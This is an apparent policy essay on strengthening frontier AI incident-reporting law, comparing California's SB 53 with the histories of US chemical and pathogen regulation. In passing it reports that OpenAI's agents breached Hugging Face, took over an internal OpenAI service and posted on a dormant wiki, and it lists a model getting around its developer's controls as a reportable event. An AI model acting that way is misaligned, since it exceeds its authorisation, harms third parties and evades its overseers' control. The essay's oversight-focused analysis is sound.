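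The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list every chemical made or processed in the United States. By 1979 the list had about 62,000 entries, and companies could keep making all of them without testing them. A company that wanted to introduce a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days ahead, but didn't have to test it first.

The law also let the EPA demand tests and restrict chemicals. But to demand a test, the agency had to go through a formal rulemaking and show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that people or the environment were exposed to large amounts of it. The EPA often couldn't show this because nobody had run the tests. GAO reported in 2005 that the agency had required testing for fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

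Asbestos was one of the five. The EPA banned most uses of it in 1989, after ten years of work. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency hadn't shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option. The EPA completed no other restriction under that section of the law until Congress rewrote it in June 2016. The new version dropped the "least burdensome" test, let the EPA order tests directly, and set deadlines for evaluating chemicals already in use.

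Congress also required companies to report which of the listed chemicals they still used. In 2019 the EPA announced that only 40,655 of 86,228 were in active use, so more than half the list was out of date. In March 2024 the agency issued its first ban under the new powers, on the one type of asbestos that companies still imported.

### Five years to a stronger pathogen law

In 1995 an Ohio man with white-supremacist ties, Larry Wayne Harris, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection. Owning them wasn't a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had obtained them. In response, Congress told the health department in 1996 to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens. From April 1997, laboratories that sent or received any of about three dozen pathogens and toxins had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and file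 a form for each transfer. A laboratory that already had anthrax didn't have to register if it made no transfers.

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. Investigators needed to know which laboratories held the bacterium, but the transfer records didn't provide a complete list. That October, Congress made it a crime to possess such agents without a peaceful purpose. A law of June 2002 then required laboratories to register if they merely possessed a listed agent. It also introduced FBI checks on everyone with access, security standards, inspections, and civil penalties of up to $500,000 for organisations.

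The government tightened the rules again after the FBI concluded that the attacker was an Army scientist, who would have had authorised access anyway. Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous agents have had to assess whether staff are suitable, before and after giving them access to those agents.

### Why the two schemes diverged

The anthrax attacks exposed the exact gap in the 1997 rule. Chemicals had disasters too, but these didn't lead Congress to fix the chemical inventory, because better testing rules weren't the obvious remedy for them. Toxic waste at Love Canal in New York led Congress to pay for cleaning up polluted sites, and the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, led it to require emergency planning and reports of toxic releases.

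Legal authority mattered at least as much. After 2002, a laboratory had to qualify before it could hold a listed pathogen, while the EPA had to build a case against each chemical. Expertise explains less than one might expect, because both agencies had it. The CDC had microbiologists who knew what to look for in a laboratory, and the EPA had toxicologists, who still spent decades unable to get the data they needed.

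The regulated industries were also very different. The pathogen rules covered a few hundred laboratories, many dependent on public money, while the chemical law covered one of the country's largest industries. Frontier AI has features of both, with only a handful of companies but a lot of money for lobbying. Two cases can't settle which factor matters most, but they suggest that a list is unlikely to become effective regulation if the regulator has to prove danger before it can ask for evidence.

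### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 included ways to strengthen its requirements. A California Assembly analysis of one version describes a state Frontier Model Division that, starting in 2027, could have updated the definition of a covered model. The bill would also have required developers to report each AI safety incident to the attorney general, according to LegiPlex, a legislative database.

Mission Local reports that eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". In his veto message, quoted by the R Street Institute, Newsom said regulation should be based on "empirical evidence and science". This was a fair point in 2024, although a bill that required companies to report incidents would have produced some of that evidence.

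SB 53 lost several of these features as it went through the legislature. In mid-2025 it still required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The California Assembly noted that this version required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but didn't require them to be able to. Before the bill passed, the audits were removed and the power to update the main definition was replaced with annual advice to the legislature.

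Even this went too far for some investors. Fortune (2025) quoted Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who warned of "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes". States can avoid a patchwork by copying each other, as New York did, but this narrowed New York's definition of a safety incident. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, theft of the weights, and a critical failure of controls, as long as the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. New York then replaced that definition with California's, under which theft counts only if somebody gets hurt. Illinois adopted the same wording, so three legislatures may now have to amend their laws to broaden the definition.

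New York's retreat is the best evidence that a light law can hold back a stronger one. When Mission Local asked Newsom's office about the veto after the Hugging Face breach, a spokesperson replied that the question ignored SB 53 and that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". She was arguing both that the state had already acted and that it could still do more.

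Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. That is plausible but not certain, because the bill applied only to models above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and LawAI points out that no public data shows whether the internal model that did most of the damage exceeded it. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Much of that time would have gone into setting up audits, which California still doesn't require.

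### OpenAI changes its position

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. On 21 August 2026, a month after admitting that its agents had breached Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and wanted developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

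The request was useful because it made the narrow definition hard to defend. Other developers can't easily call a change unworkable when the company that had the incident says the law should have covered it. But OpenAI's proposed definition was also narrow. It closely fit the Hugging Face breach, covering conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It probably wouldn't cover the agents' takeover of an internal OpenAI service on 5 July, which had no outside victim, or the posts they left on a dormant German wiki. It also wouldn't cover the pathogen discovery in the earlier example.

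OpenAI describes its strategy as "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had followed the company's lobbying on SB 53, welcomed the request but found its claim to have supported the law "a little funny". The request came in the last days of the legislative session, which ended with the definition unchanged.

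### The September order and what California has adopted

On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He asked for proposals for outside evaluation, independent checks on companies' safety frameworks, and a "kill switch". He also asked for a list of reportable events that included "a range of loss-of-control incidents". SB 1047 had contained versions of several of these ideas.

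The agencies' 85-page report came out on 18 November. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) lists its recommendations, which include:

- reporting critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days;
- licensing auditors, and considering whether state officials should assign them to companies;
- letting the state order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system;
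- making developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI research, and allowing the state to limit the practice;
- protecting contractors and former employees who act as whistleblowers.

If the law had also covered the events of 5 July, a 48-hour deadline would have expired on 7 July, the day OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations. The idea of assigning auditors addresses a problem that Rif Saurous of METR, an auditor himself, had described at a state Senate hearing. He said evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

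Most of this is still only a recommendation. Governor Newsom of California signed two relevant laws in 2026 and told agencies to speed up their work on them. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws should make it easier to find a good auditor, but neither appears to require frontier developers to hire one. Illinois has gone further by requiring audits. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the breach without waiting for a better reporting law.

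By 1 December, four California lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026). Newsom said he would issue a second order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before the bills passed. He would like a special session because its laws could take effect sooner than an ordinary bill passed in 2027, which would normally take effect in January 2028. The decision will probably fall to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, who has called the report "a starting point that I will build on".

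Congress passed the pathogen law just under nine months after the first anthrax letters. As a rough comparison, California would have stronger reporting rules by April 2027 if it moved at the same speed. But the anthrax attacks killed five people, whereas nobody died in the Hugging Face breach, so public alarm may fade before legislators vote.

### The LawAI and GovAI amendments

LawAI wrote its proposals as amendments to SB 53. GovAI, a research organisation, made seven broader recommendations for states and the EU.

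| Issue | LawAI | GovAI |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Report them, plus anything else the developer thinks matters to public safety, health or national security | Report them |
| Models covered | All of a frontier developer's foundation models, whatever their training compute | Include models in training, evaluation and internal use |
| Changing the definition later | Cal OES can add categories by regulation | Not among its seven recommendations |
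| Investigation | Cal OES can demand records and examine systems | Independent investigators for serious incidents and near misses |
| Tracing an agent to its developer | Not among its amendments | Require more reliable methods |
| Reports between incidents | Quarterly risk reports, with an update within 24 hours if risk rises substantially | Not among its seven recommendations |
| Legal protection for candour | Not among its SB 53 amendments | Try it out for early, frank reports |
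| Learning from incidents | Confidential warnings to other developers at risk; anonymised public findings | Developers plan repairs, someone checks them, and the industry shares the lessons |

LawAI's most important amendment would make four kinds of event reportable as soon as they happen, even if nobody is hurt: unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and disruption of critical infrastructure. Either proposal would have covered the takeover of OpenAI's internal service.

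The proposals differ more on the pathogen example. An evaluator's discovery isn't an incident and may not be a near miss, so GovAI's list doesn't clearly cover it. LawAI's periodic reports would have to include any finding that a model has reached a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. If the risk was substantially higher than last reported, the developer would have to tell Cal OES within 24 hours, whereas under the current SB 53 the state might wait about thirteen weeks.

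GovAI's amendments are stronger on what happens after a report. Tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which didn't know for several days whose agent had attacked it. GovAI's repair plans are valuable because a company can file a prompt, honest report and then leave the fault in place. The two sets of amendments rarely conflict, so California could adopt most of both. If it had time for only one change, LawAI's new definition would be the right choice, because the state can't investigate incidents it doesn't know about.

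### Pressure from Washington

Federal politicians could weaken state laws before the states strengthen them. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Governor of California objected in *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) that the order threatened the state's frontier AI law and its protections for children. A president can't repeal a state law alone. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move to override state AI laws since the order.

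Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. A draft bill from June 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

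Seven weeks later, both politicians backed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would set uniform national rules on transparency, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. The bill would also require independent audits, which California's law doesn't. Its sponsors want to avoid differing state rules, so states would probably lose some freedom to add their own.

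The bill hasn't become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 expires and must be reintroduced. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, writes that the Democrats' gains in the November midterms won't end the patchwork but could lead to a federal standard.

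Pre-emption of state laws can win industry support for a stronger federal law. Chemical manufacturers came to support the 2016 reform partly because states had begun restricting chemicals, and the reform limited what states could do in future. A similar bargain could work for AI if the federal law defined incidents well and an agency could enforce it. A federal law that copied SB 53's definition and barred states from improving it would be worse than no federal law.

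A change of government is a simpler threat. Trump revoked Biden's compute-reporting order on his first day in office, and Becerra could revoke N-9-26 just as easily, though he seems unlikely to. SB 53 is safer because only the legislature, the voters, a court or Congress can remove it.

### Features that make strengthening easier

A power to change definitions by regulation would help most, because legislators wouldn't have to reopen the law after each surprise. New York's office already has some of this power. But rulemaking can be slow. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government still hadn't settled what counts as reportable, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The statute should therefore start with a usable definition that the agency can widen later. The agency also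 shouldn't have to prove that a model is dangerous before asking for its test results, or it could face the same problem the EPA had with chemicals.

Staffing limits what any new power can achieve. The same institute examined a proposed framework under which CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, would have to test each frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it anyway if the tests ran past a deadline. The requirement would therefore ensure full testing before release only if CAISI had the capacity to finish on time.

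Review dates work best when the reviewer can act on the findings. The health department must review its list of dangerous pathogens at least every two years, and can itself change the list. California's annual review of SB 53 can only produce advice. An expiry date would force legislators to decide, but it would also let opponents end the law by doing nothing.

Letting agencies share data helps them find out when a rule isn't working. If Cal OES could share its quarterly summaries with New York and Illinois, as LawAI proposes, officials could see whether a company was describing the same risk differently in each state. Legislators will get a cruder test in January 2027, when Cal OES's first annual summary of incidents is due. If it lists no critical safety incidents for the year of the Hugging Face breach, legislators will have official evidence that the reporting threshold is too high.
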